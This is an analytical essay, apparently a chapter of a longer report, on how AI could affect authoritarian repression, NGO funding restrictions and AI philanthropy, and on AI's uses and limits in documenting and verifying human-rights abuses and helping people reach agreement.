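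Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, legislators and television owners on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori, and filmed many of the payments. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast one of the videos, and within about two months Fujimori had left the country and lost the presidency. In South Korea, President Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979.

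The basic difficulty appears even in a much simpler model than Dragu and Przeworski's. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, and an agency's effort *a*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that he stays. Effort lowers the agency's payoff by 50*a*². The ruler cannot see how hard the agency works, so he promises it a reward *b* if he stays in power. The agency does best by choosing *a* = *b*/100, which leaves the ruler with an average of (100 − *b*) × *b*/100. That is highest when *b* is 50, so the ruler promises the agency half the value of staying in power and still has only a 50% chance of staying.

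If AI could do the same work at the same cost and the ruler controlled it directly, he would choose full effort, pay 50 and be sure to survive. The certainty comes from the numbers chosen for the example, but the comparison shows why a ruler might want software even if it were no better than the agents it replaced, since he would not have to share power with it.

Spending more on human agents may not achieve the same thing. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) uses a formal model to show that higher security budgets can go with weaker repression where corruption and similar problems are severe. A ruler who fails to prevent mass opposition may then also depend on the army. According to *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013), only the military can defeat large, organized and potentially violent opposition, and it exploits that position to intervene in politics. Preventive repression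 by AI could therefore protect a ruler from his own generals as well as from the public, even before machines replaced any soldiers.

However, someone still has to run the system, and that person can also search it for the ruler's secrets. A few engineers might know which ministers had met in private and what the ruler's family had said about him. The ruler could split the work among rival teams, as many dictators have done with their secret police, but teams that hide information from each other are more likely to miss a plot. He could also use the AI to watch the engineers, if he had a way to check its reports without relying on those engineers.

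## Funding restrictions and concentrated wealth

A government can also weaken a group by cutting off its money. A human rights organization without money can't pay the lawyers who file its petitions or the investigators who interview victims. Many governments have passed laws that keep money from such groups, and in 2025 the United States, then the largest foreign donor, ended much of its aid. AI is creating fortunes large enough to replace what these groups have lost, but groups that accept the money may hesitate to criticize the people who gave it.

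### Who can take the money away

Funding limits a group's independence most when one person or office can withdraw a large share of it. Suppose a group gets $600,000 a year from 12,000 members, who pay $50 each, and $400,000 from a foundation. Taking a position that makes 5% of the members quit would cost the group $30,000 a year. A position that offends the foundation could cost it $400,000, so its director will probably worry more about the foundation.

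Dues are the hardest source of funding for any one person to withdraw, and the members who pay them can also vote and march. But dues fall when members lose their jobs, and a government can interrupt them if employers collect them, as Tunisia's did to the UGTT. Small gifts from the public are also hard for any one person to withdraw, but they often arrive when a crisis is in the news and stop afterwards.

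Foundations can pay for years of unpopular work, such as defending prisoners, that few members would support. They also decide which problems deserve the money. In poorer countries, foreign donors often fund such work because local donors get little tax relief or fear retribution, as Chaudhry (2022) notes in *The Assault on Civil Society*. State funding can be generous, and some governments pay it by a formula that ministers can't easily change. But a ministry that reviews grants every year can punish a critic by not renewing its grant.

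### The legal tools

Funding laws do much to determine civic space, the legal and practical room that groups have to organize, raise money, speak and protest. The best-known example is Russia's 2012 law, which forced groups that received foreign money and engaged in political activity to register as "foreign agents", a term that suggests spying. Governments that copy it often cite the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, but the American law covers people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, and accepting a foreign grant does not by itself meet that test.

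Other laws limit foreign funding directly. Ethiopia capped it in 2009, and El Salvador imposed a 30% tax in 2025 on foreign money that registered groups receive. Since 2020 India has required groups to receive foreign donations through a single bank branch in New Delhi, where officials can easily monitor the money. Chaudhry found that between 1990 and 2013, 38 countries required government approval for foreign funding, 24 had outright prohibitions and 12 made the money pass through government banks.

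Governments can also withdraw a group's tax advantages. If an American donor can deduct gifts at a 35% tax rate, giving $100 to a charity costs the donor $65. If the charity loses its tax status, it receives only $65 for the same cost to the donor. Many foundations would stop giving, because grants to groups without that status involve extra legal work and risk.

Some regulation of funding is reasonable. Voters may want to know who pays for a campaign, and foreign money has encouraged "briefcase" organizations, which exist mainly to collect grants. Western officials have also made statements that suspicious governments can cite. In 2001, US Secretary of State Colin Powell called American non-governmental organizations (NGOs) "such a force multiplier for us". Requiring groups to disclose large foreign grants addresses these concerns without stopping the grants.

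### Why governments choose law over violence

Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, studied 153 low- and middle-income countries from 1993 to 2012 and found that 39 had adopted laws restricting foreign aid to local NGOs. They estimated that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of foreign aid (about 2.7 times as much aid, assuming a natural logarithm) raised the probability of adopting such a law by 6.7%, and that the combination of aid and a recent competitive election raised it by 11%. They argue that rulers see foreign aid to NGOs as help for their opponents and restrict it after an election has frightened them.

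These effects may be modest. Thirty-nine laws in 153 countries over 20 years is a rate of a little over 1% per country per year, and a proportional increase of 6.7% would barely change that rate.

Chaudhry asked why a government would suppress NGOs by law instead of jailing or beating activists. Violence works quickly, but it can violate treaties, expose officials to prosecution and bring more people into the streets, and police may refuse to carry it out. A law takes months to pass, but many citizens will see it as ordinary regulation, and foreign governments seldom do more than complain. A law can also work without prosecutions. The sponsor of Russia's 2015 law on "undesirable organizations" compared it to a "weapon hanging on the wall" that never fires.

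Chaudhry's data for 1990 to 2013 fit this theory. Each step up a seven-point scale of competition in legislative elections was associated with about 31% higher odds of barriers to foreign funding, but competition had no significant link to violence against activists. More protests were associated with more violence but not with more funding barriers. Countries with higher overall democracy scores had fewer barriers, so these barriers were most likely where elections were competitive but other checks on the government were weak. The protest counts came from *New York Times* reports and the violence counts from Amnesty International, and both sources cover some countries better than others.

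The two studies seem to disagree about aid. Dupuy and colleagues found more restrictions where more aid arrived, while Chaudhry found fewer barriers to foreign funding where aid was larger relative to the economy. Both could be right, because a ruler has a reason to restrict foreign money for local groups but also a reason to hold back if the government's own budget depends on aid. Christensen and Weinstein's *Defunding Dissent* (2013) similarly found that governments restricted foreign funding when they felt vulnerable at home, but that fear of international retaliation could restrain them.

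### Ethiopia's 10% limit

Ethiopia's government used violence first and law later, as Chaudhry's theory would predict. In the 2005 election the opposition did far better than the ruling party had expected. NGOs had sponsored televised debates and gone to court for the right to monitor the polls. *Civil Society Under Assault* (Brechenmacher 2017) reports that the authorities arrested about 20,000 people during the protests that followed the election. The funding law came in early 2009, after the protests had ended and before the 2010 election.

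Under the law, only groups that raised at least 90% of their money inside Ethiopia could work on human rights, democracy, equality, conflict resolution or the justice system. They could not accept anonymous gifts, and the regulator could demand details of every donor. *Stifling Human Rights Work* (Amnesty International, 2012) quotes an activist who said people were "afraid of the consequences" of giving. Most Ethiopians also had little to give. Groups could spend no more than 30% of their budgets on administration, which the law defined broadly to include travel and staff benefits.

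Between 2009 and 2011, the number of registered local NGOs fell 25%, from 2,275 to 1,701, while the number of international ones fell only from 266 to 262. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* puts the fall among human rights NGOs at 90%, and Brechenmacher reports that only about 10% of 125 local rights groups registered again.

That does not mean that more than 100 rights groups closed, because some switched to development work, which they could still do with foreign money. Amnesty International learned of at least 17 that had switched, including the Organization for Social Justice in Ethiopia, which became the Organization for Social Development. Others closed, and some activists fled the country. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015), in *Who Survived?*, add that most briefcase organizations disappeared too, so the overall fall of 25% overstates how much useful work stopped.

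The Human Rights Council, Ethiopia's oldest human rights organization, kept its mission, but its annual budget fell from $351,000 in 2008 to $26,300 in 2011. It closed nine of its 12 branch offices and cut 85% of its staff. It had 9.5 million birr in the bank, about 21 times its 2011 budget, but the regulator froze the accounts. A court upheld the freeze in October 2011, although the organization had raised some of the money from its own members. The Ethiopian Women Lawyers Association, which had given free legal aid to more than 17,000 women, cut 70% of its staff and closed its emergency hotline.

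The ruling party and its allies won 99.6% of the seats in parliament in 2010 and all of them in 2015. The funding law contributed to these results, but the party also used local offices to watch households and withhold government services. The law did not prevent mass protests in 2015 and 2016, when security forces killed at least 500 people. By then, few local organizations could still investigate the killings.

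### After the repeal

The protests helped bring a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, to power in 2018, and his government replaced the law in 2019. By July 2021 Ethiopia had 2,460 registered local NGOs, more than before the 2009 law, though the total does not show how many worked on rights.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) commissioned 11 case studies of what followed. Ten of the 11 organizations considered renewed access to foreign money the most important change, and seven said they censored themselves less, according to ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026). Rights and governance groups returned to work they had dropped or hidden. But the case studies cover only organizations still operating, so they offer little evidence about those that closed for good.

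The government also kept several controls. According to ICNL, groups still need written permission to open a bank account, and foreign organizations may not observe elections or educate voters. In late 2024 the regulator suspended five prominent rights groups but later lifted the suspensions, according to Amnesty International USA. In July 2025 Human Rights Watch warned in *Ethiopia* (2025) that draft amendments would dismantle the 2019 reforms. One version would have stopped suspended groups from appealing to a court. The government may since have softened the draft, which was still pending in late 2026.

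### When foreign donors leave

Access to foreign money helps organizations only while donors keep giving it. In January 2025 President Trump froze most American foreign aid. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration was cancelling 83% of US Agency for International Development (USAID) programs, and the agency closed that July. Organizations that had survived hostile governments lost grants because of a decision in Washington unrelated to their work.

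Donors also tend to leave when a government makes their work difficult. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023) examined every country that received aid between 1981 and 2012 and found that donors scaled back after governments passed laws against NGOs. Groups can therefore lose more funding than a law directly prohibits.

The American aid cuts could make new restrictions on foreign funding less likely, because governments have less reason to restrict it when less of it reaches their critics. But the cuts could also make crackdowns easier, because the United States can't punish a government by withdrawing aid it has already ended. That seems more dangerous where a ruler fears local critics regardless of who funds them.

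### Georgia and Hungary

Georgia has used most of the available tools against independent groups within two years. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) describes laws and politically motivated investigations that are "decimating" these groups. *Human Rights Watch* (2026), a summary of the report in the Georgian newspaper The Messenger, describes two of the laws. A 2024 law made groups register as serving a foreign power if they got more than 20% of their money from abroad. A 2025 law on foreign agents carries up to five years in prison.

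Foreign donors now need government approval for each grant, and accepting an unapproved one can lead to up to six years in prison. The government rejected a British-funded project to monitor elections. It also froze the accounts of 12 organizations during an investigation of the 2024 protests. One of them had raised enough money to last through 2026 but could not access it.

Georgia's government offered an alternative in April 2025, when it created an agency to give groups grants from the state budget. In September 2026 Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that the agency would close by the end of the year and called NGOs an "artificial phenomenon", according to The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026). *Exile, Expulsion, and an Uncertain Future* (Gvadzabia, 2026) reports that Western foundations are leaving too, and that many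 blame the laws.

Hungary, by contrast, abolished its Sovereignty Protection Office on 30 June 2026. Viktor Orbán's government had set up the office, which began work in February 2024. It targeted journalists, academics and civil society groups that received foreign money, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). The Tisza party promised to abolish the office and defeated Orbán in the 2026 election. Parliament voted 135 to 44 for abolition, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026).

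In Hungary and Ethiopia, the restrictions ended after voters or protesters helped bring about a change of leadership. Groups short of money recovered because other people still had leverage over the government. If AI reduced that leverage, a funding law that would last ten years today might last much longer.

### Pressure on American nonprofits

In November 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let the Treasury secretary revoke the tax-exempt status of groups the secretary considered "terrorist supporting". The Senate did not pass it. In a September 2025 memorandum, Trump told investigators to examine who funds organized political violence and told the tax authorities to make sure no tax-exempt group does so. The administration presented the memorandum as a response to political killings. Critics feared that its broad description of the beliefs behind the violence,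 which included "anti-capitalism", would lead donors to avoid lawful groups on the left.

American groups have protections that Georgian ones lack. Federal law forbids the president from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer. A group that loses its tax-exempt status can challenge the decision in court, but its donors may leave long before a judge rules.

In December 2025, the CIVICUS Monitor, which rates civic space in 198 countries and territories, lowered the United States from "narrowed" to "obstructed", the middle of its five categories. It placed 83 countries and territories in the two worst categories, compared with 67 in 2020. About 7% of the world's people lived in the two best, half the share of a year earlier. Most of that fall came from lower ratings for the United States, Germany, France and Italy, which together have almost 7% of the world's population, so it does not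 mean that conditions worsened everywhere that year.

### How large the AI fortunes are

AI could reduce what many people can give collectively and increase what a few rich donors can give. A union with 100,000 members who each earn $50,000 and pay 1.5% in dues collects $75 million a year. If half the members lose their jobs to AI, it loses $37.5 million. A donor worth $10 billion could replace that every year with less than 0.4% of their fortune, but the union would then risk losing half its income if it offended that donor. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues more generally that the very rich can outbid everyone else for political influence, and that AI will widen the gap unless governments redistribute the gains.

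The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received a 26% stake when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, roughly eight times the endowment of the Ford Foundation, long one of the main supporters of human rights groups. The OpenAI Foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks. In December 2025 it announced grants totalling $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits.

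Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading that November. At that price, a founder who held 1% of the company would give $14 billion to charity. Watchdogs may receive only a small part of such gifts, because philanthropists usually spend most of their money on causes such as health and education, but even 1% of $14 billion would be $140 million.

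AI money is also going directly into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. An organization with annual dues of $50 would need 2.5 million members to raise as much in a year as Leading the Future said it did in 2025.

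### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. The subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing over its plans to restructure. One went to Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the law.

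OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode said Musk had not funded it. The Midas Project, another subpoena recipient, denied any connection with Musk. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers had since refused to cover the group.

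OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about the funding of an organization that had joined the case, but its request for messages about a state law is harder to explain that way. The burden was also very unequal, because a group with a handful of employees may spend weeks responding to a subpoena that a company with hundreds of lawyers can send in an afternoon.

### What donors get for their money

The best evidence on donor influence concerns corporate foundations. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared the comments that companies and nonprofits filed on proposed American regulations. After a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely. Regulators may therefore have mistaken the company's views for those of an independent group. The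 researchers followed the same pairs of donors and recipients over time, so the pattern probably isn't only due to companies funding groups that already agreed with them. Some of it could still be due to a company and a nonprofit developing the same new interest at the same time.

Donors rarely have to threaten the groups they fund to influence them. In 2017 New America, a Washington research institute, parted with its team of antitrust researchers. It had received more than $21 million from Google and the family foundation of Google's chairman, and the team's leader, Barry Lynn, had recently praised a European fine against Google. New America said it acted because of Lynn's behavior toward colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Google influenced it, and staff at other institutes may become more careful about criticizing donors either way.

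Donors can also change which problem a group works on. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Garland Fund, a foundation, steered the NAACP away from its campaign against racist violence and toward education in the 1920s and 1930s. The fund's money helped start the legal campaign that ended with the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, though education may not have been what the NAACP's members most wanted to work on at the time.

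Some newly rich donors have also funded criticism of powerful companies. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, has funded campaigners who want to break up or regulate large technology companies. AI's richest donors disagree with one another, as their political committees show, so a watchdog group might find one AI founder willing to pay for scrutiny of another's company. The group would have more trouble finding a donor for a cause that threatens all of them, such as a heavy tax on AI wealth. Where a government has deprived human rights groups of money, a donor with no interests in the country may be much better than no donor.

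### Money that is harder to withdraw

Groups can reduce their dependence on a donor by limiting how much of their budget any one source provides and by publishing their funding sources. They can also earn income, for example by selling training or research services. Eight of the 11 Ethiopian organizations in ICNL's case studies considered earned income increasingly important. But selling training leaves a group less time to help victims of abuse, and few customers will pay for an investigation of the police.

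An endowment gives a group more freedom. If a donor gives $20 million outright and the group spends 4% a year, it has $800,000 annually that the donor can't take back. AI founders who want independent watchdogs could give this way, ideally through trustees they don't choose. But an endowment doesn't protect a group from the state, as the Human Rights Council's frozen savings showed. An endowment also makes it easier for a group's leaders to ignore its members.

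Public funding can reach groups that no rich person likes, but Georgia's short-lived agency shows the risk of letting ministers control the money. Since the 1990s, Hungary has let taxpayers direct 1% of their income tax to an organization of their choice, so officials do not pick the recipients. However, people with higher incomes direct more money and those without taxable income direct none, so the scheme would shrink if AI reduced wages.

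Vouchers would avoid that problem. Seattle gives eligible residents four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates in city elections, and a government could do the same for civic groups. In a country with 50 million adults, giving each a $20 voucher every year would provide up to $1 billion annually, and an unemployed person would receive the same amount to donate as an AI founder. A hostile government could still abolish the vouchers or exclude groups it disliked. Exclusions would be easier to challenge if an independent body decided which groups were eligible and a court could review its decisions.

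## AI as a means of monitoring and resisting violations

A human rights group that has lost funding can still investigate abuses if AI lets a smaller staff do the same work. But evidence alone doesn't hurt a government. After investigators detect a violation, verify it and make it public, enough people have to agree that it was a violation, and some of them have to respond in a way that hurts the government. AI already helps with the early steps, which mostly involve handling information, but it helps less with the later ones, which require people to take risks.

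### Detecting abuses

On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, took the city of El Fasher. Yale University researchers found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in satellite images from the following month, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). One cemetery had about 90 burial mounds from the weeks before the takeover but no new ones in the month after it, according to Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’*. The lack of new graves was suspicious because so many people were dying.

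In March 2026 the same lab reported that the RSF had burned at least 41 farming communities near the city, according to allAfrica's *'RSF Razed North Darfur Farming Communities to Induce Famine'*. The researchers used heat readings from NASA satellites and measurements of vegetation. The fires dated from spring 2024, so the findings came much too late to save the crops. News coverage of the two investigations does not mention AI, so they mainly show what satellites and skilled analysts can do.

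AI had a clearer role in a 2026 Human Rights Watch report on killings of civilians in Burkina Faso. The organization's eight-person digital investigations team used AI to analyze nearly 40,000 social media posts. It could not have worked at that scale without AI, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026), though the report still took two years.

Journalists have used similar methods on leaks and public records. For the Pandora Papers, a 2021 investigation of offshore wealth, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used machine learning to find particular forms among 11.9 million files. In 2025 a group of California universities and newsrooms opened a database that AI helped organize, with about 1.5 million pages of police records on nearly 12,000 cases of force and misconduct. In Ukraine, Transparency International introduced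 software in 2018 that flags suspicious government contracts. The organization reported that monitors using the software found 26% more tenders in which officials seemed to have chosen the winner without good reason.

Organizations seldom publish error rates for this work, but a simple example shows why missed documents matter more than false alarms. Suppose 500 of a million leaked documents are important, and software finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Journalists would have to read about 10,400 documents to find 450 important ones. At 50 an hour, that takes about 209 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for the whole leak. They can discard the false alarms as they read, but they won't see the 50 important documents the software missed.

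Errors are more dangerous when AI handles a witness's own words. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper transcription software in 2023 and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. Nearly 40% of the inventions could do harm, for example by adding violence the speaker had not mentioned. That year the news site Rest of World described an Afghan woman whose asylum claim failed partly because translation software had changed "I" to "we", so her written statement no longer matched her interview. The tools have since improved, but people use them more routinely. Journalists who answered a May 2026 survey commonly used AI for document analysis, transcription and translation, according to BECID's *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists*.

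Some abuses leave little evidence for software to find. A satellite can photograph a burned village but not the inside of a torture cell, so documenting torture still depends on someone who was there being willing to talk.

### When anyone can fake a video

Verification usually means showing that a photo or video comes from the place and time its source claims. In August 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat asked 24 AI models and tools where its staff had taken 20 holiday photos. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to recognize a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Most of the models invented an answer at some point, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

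Chatbots can also confirm fakes. Staff at WITNESS, an organization that helps people document abuses on video, used AI to make a video labeled as security footage from the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested which crossing it showed. Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked a neutral question, but agreed that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires when they said they had read this. They describe these tests in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is research using public material). Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the software that creates fake videos has improved too.

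The WITNESS staff also describe a video of an Israeli strike in Tehran in June 2025. The strike definitely happened. Some fact-checkers matched the buildings to a real street and judged the video genuine, while specialists in detecting AI found signs of manipulation, such as blurring and an explosion that affected people and motorcycles unnaturally. The two groups never settled whether the video was genuine. Matching the location shows only that the place is real, because a forger can add bodies to real footage of it.

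Fakes also give the guilty an excuse to dismiss real evidence. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a real scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could easily make a convincing fake video, so video may no longer offer that protection.

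As recordings become less convincing on their own, the reputation of whoever vouches for them matters more. An organization that has been accurate for 20 years can say that its staff know the person who filmed a massacre and have spoken to other witnesses, while a stranger who posts the same video cannot. Standing organizations may therefore become more important for verification even as AI takes over some of their work. CNTI (2026), a research center on news and technology, reviewed existing research and similarly concluded that AI expands what investigative journalists can examine but does not replace their core functions.

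AI can also help publicize findings, for example by translating a report into 20 languages in an afternoon, but it cannot make editors or officials care. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Saudi border guards had killed hundreds of Ethiopian migrants, and it sought wide coverage to embarrass the Saudi government. Germany then suspended a training program for the guards. Sam Dubberley, who directs the organization's technology and investigations division, told The Independent that the killings slowed "for a while at least".

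### Can AI help people agree that a line was crossed?

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the leading experiment on AI and agreement, published as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then chose a winner by simulating a ranked-choice election. Members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

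Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. Groups were closer to agreement after the discussions, with the gap between the majority's and minority's shares about eight percentage points wider. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge, so the mediation seems to have caused the convergence.

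The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. A dispute over whether a popular president has broken the constitution may be more like Brexit, because people's answers depend on which side they already support.

Later trials have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best candidate when each member knew things the others did not. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. Each condition had only 46 groups, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

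*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 people, in which groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants preferred having one, mainly because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but participation became no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under those same conditions.

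One possible explanation for the results is that the first task had a correct answer that members could find by pooling what they knew, while the second depended on what they valued. Deciding whether a government has violated a right involves both facts and values. AI may help people establish that police entered a union's office without a warrant, but it may do less to persuade those who think the union deserved it.

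The steering that Parisi and colleagues found is especially dangerous in politics. A government or company that ran the mediator could tilt the outcome while participants felt they had been heard. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that designers can change how the system combines opinions, for example to give a minority more weight. They want principles of fairness built into such systems, and they want tools that continuously check whether the mediator follows those principles.

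*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes the best example from a real conflict, a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues. They then held a joint dialogue, in which participants submitted statements anonymously and voted on one another's. Software identified the statements with support from all three groups, and GPT-4 condensed them into a list. Representatives of each side reviewed the list before a final vote.

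Five demands to world leaders won at least 90% support in all three groups. Each group put an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. The organizers turned the demands into a joint letter, which gave the peacebuilders a common position to lobby for. But the participants were already devoted to peace work, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. The letter also gave the peacebuilders no leverage over either side in the war.

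AI mediators can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them, read the results and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this limit on human attention and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That might produce agreement much faster. But if 5,000 AI representatives agree that an arrest was unlawful, the people they represent may not know about the agreement, and those people have had no chance to see how committed the others are.

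### From agreement to risky action

Agreeing with a cause and acting on it appear to be quite separate. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models talked to British adults about real petitions for roughly seven minutes. Compared with a control group, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the AI versions that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. Giving people facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

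The AI won signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. That could help a union or a church, since many of its members agree with its leaders but never act. Even simple reminders can work. According to *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, a chatbot that reminded its users to vote and told them where and when raised turnout by 1.8 points in a 2019 American election.

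Nobody in these experiments risked going to prison or losing a job. A British adult who signs a petition gives a name and an email address and may get some unwanted messages. There is no comparable evidence that AI can persuade people to join an illegal strike, and testing this ethically would be hard.

An experiment in Hong Kong suggests that even accurate information can discourage action. Before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many of their classmates planned to take part. Students who learned that more classmates planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). As in Fearon's model, they could leave the protesting to others. In a more dangerous protest, a larger expected crowd might instead encourage people to join by making each of them safer.

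Organizations already have ways to turn agreement into action, such as the strike ballot. Members learn how many colleagues want to walk out before any of them does, and anyone who then goes to work has to face the others. AI could run such votes more quickly or collect promises to act only if enough others do. But any government that obtained the record of those promises would have a list of its opponents.

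### Evidence without punishment

In El Fasher, the investigators had strong evidence within days of the city's fall, but they had no power over the RSF. Nathaniel Raymond of the Yale lab told Fox News that President Trump had "unique leverage to stop the killing", because he could press the United Arab Emirates to stop arming the group. American intelligence agencies had reportedly concluded that the Emirates had increased its arms shipments to the RSF.

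Courts can have the same problem. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos that appeared to show him carrying out or ordering executions. The videos were easy to find because they had circulated on social media. But the court has no police force, and al-Werfalli was still free when gunmen killed him in Benghazi in 2021. Better software might have helped prosecutors prepare the case sooner, but the court would still have depended on others to arrest him.

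### The case for optimism

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) takes a broader view and expects AI to shift power toward citizens by making expertise cheap. People could have AI agents compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with past statements, and politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge, but only about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

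Page's other example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to look for suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. It shows how AI can do tedious checks that few volunteers would want to do by hand. But such checks depend on access to records, and Rosie could not work if Brazil's Congress stopped publishing the claims. Page recognizes that AI could instead let a government watch every citizen, and thinks the hopeful outcome requires that AI agents serve their users and that companies have limited influence over what those agents tell people.

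George and Klaus (2026) survey the field in *AI and Democracy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organization. They include projects led by civil society groups, such as Amnesty International's toolkit for detecting spyware on phones. But they find that projects led by governments or technology companies tend to have more resources and can have larger and more immediate effects. They also find little documentation of what AI deliberation tools have achieved outside small experiments.

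Whoever leads a project also influences which questions it covers. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, an AI-assisted consultation found that residents agreed on priorities such as roads and traffic. A government is much less likely to sponsor a consultation on whether it has violated the constitution.

Governments also have far more data and computing power than the groups that watch them. This matters less for exposing a single abuse, since one leaked order can be enough, while a government trying to stop all organized opposition needs information about almost everyone. Governments' greater advantage is that they can withhold evidence. Iran's internet blackout in 2026 made it harder for Human Rights Watch to obtain and verify information about the war, although its investigators still reached some people through messaging apps.

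### Who can switch the tools off?

Groups that rely on a technology company can lose their tools without warning. After Bellingcat's first round of tests in June 2025, OpenAI replaced old models, withdrawing the one that had been best at identifying where photos were taken. Bellingcat found the new model considerably worse at this task.

Political pressure can have the same effect. The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported that May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative. Later in 2025, YouTube deleted the accounts of three Palestinian human rights groups under American sanctions, removing more than 700 videos. Activists in China, Russia and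 Iran already have no official access to ChatGPT or Claude.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial answer. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a group already has, and the group can keep witnesses' names on its own computers, whereas a company may store what people type into its chatbot. The main drawback used to be lower quality, but by late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, were only some months behind the best closed ones.

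A delay of some months hardly matters to a group sorting testimony. Cost matters more, because the largest open models need expensive servers. A group that rents them depends on a company again, though it can switch companies more easily. Smaller models that run on a good laptop can handle much of the transcription and translation, but they make more mistakes.

The origin of the best open models is another concern. Chinese developers have to follow their government's censorship rules, and some earlier Chinese models repeated official positions or refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. A group investigating abuses against Uyghurs would need to test whether a model left material about Xinjiang out of its summaries. Open weights protect groups from losing access to a model, but they don't give groups an advantage over governments, which can download the same models.

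### How far monitoring can replace lost leverage

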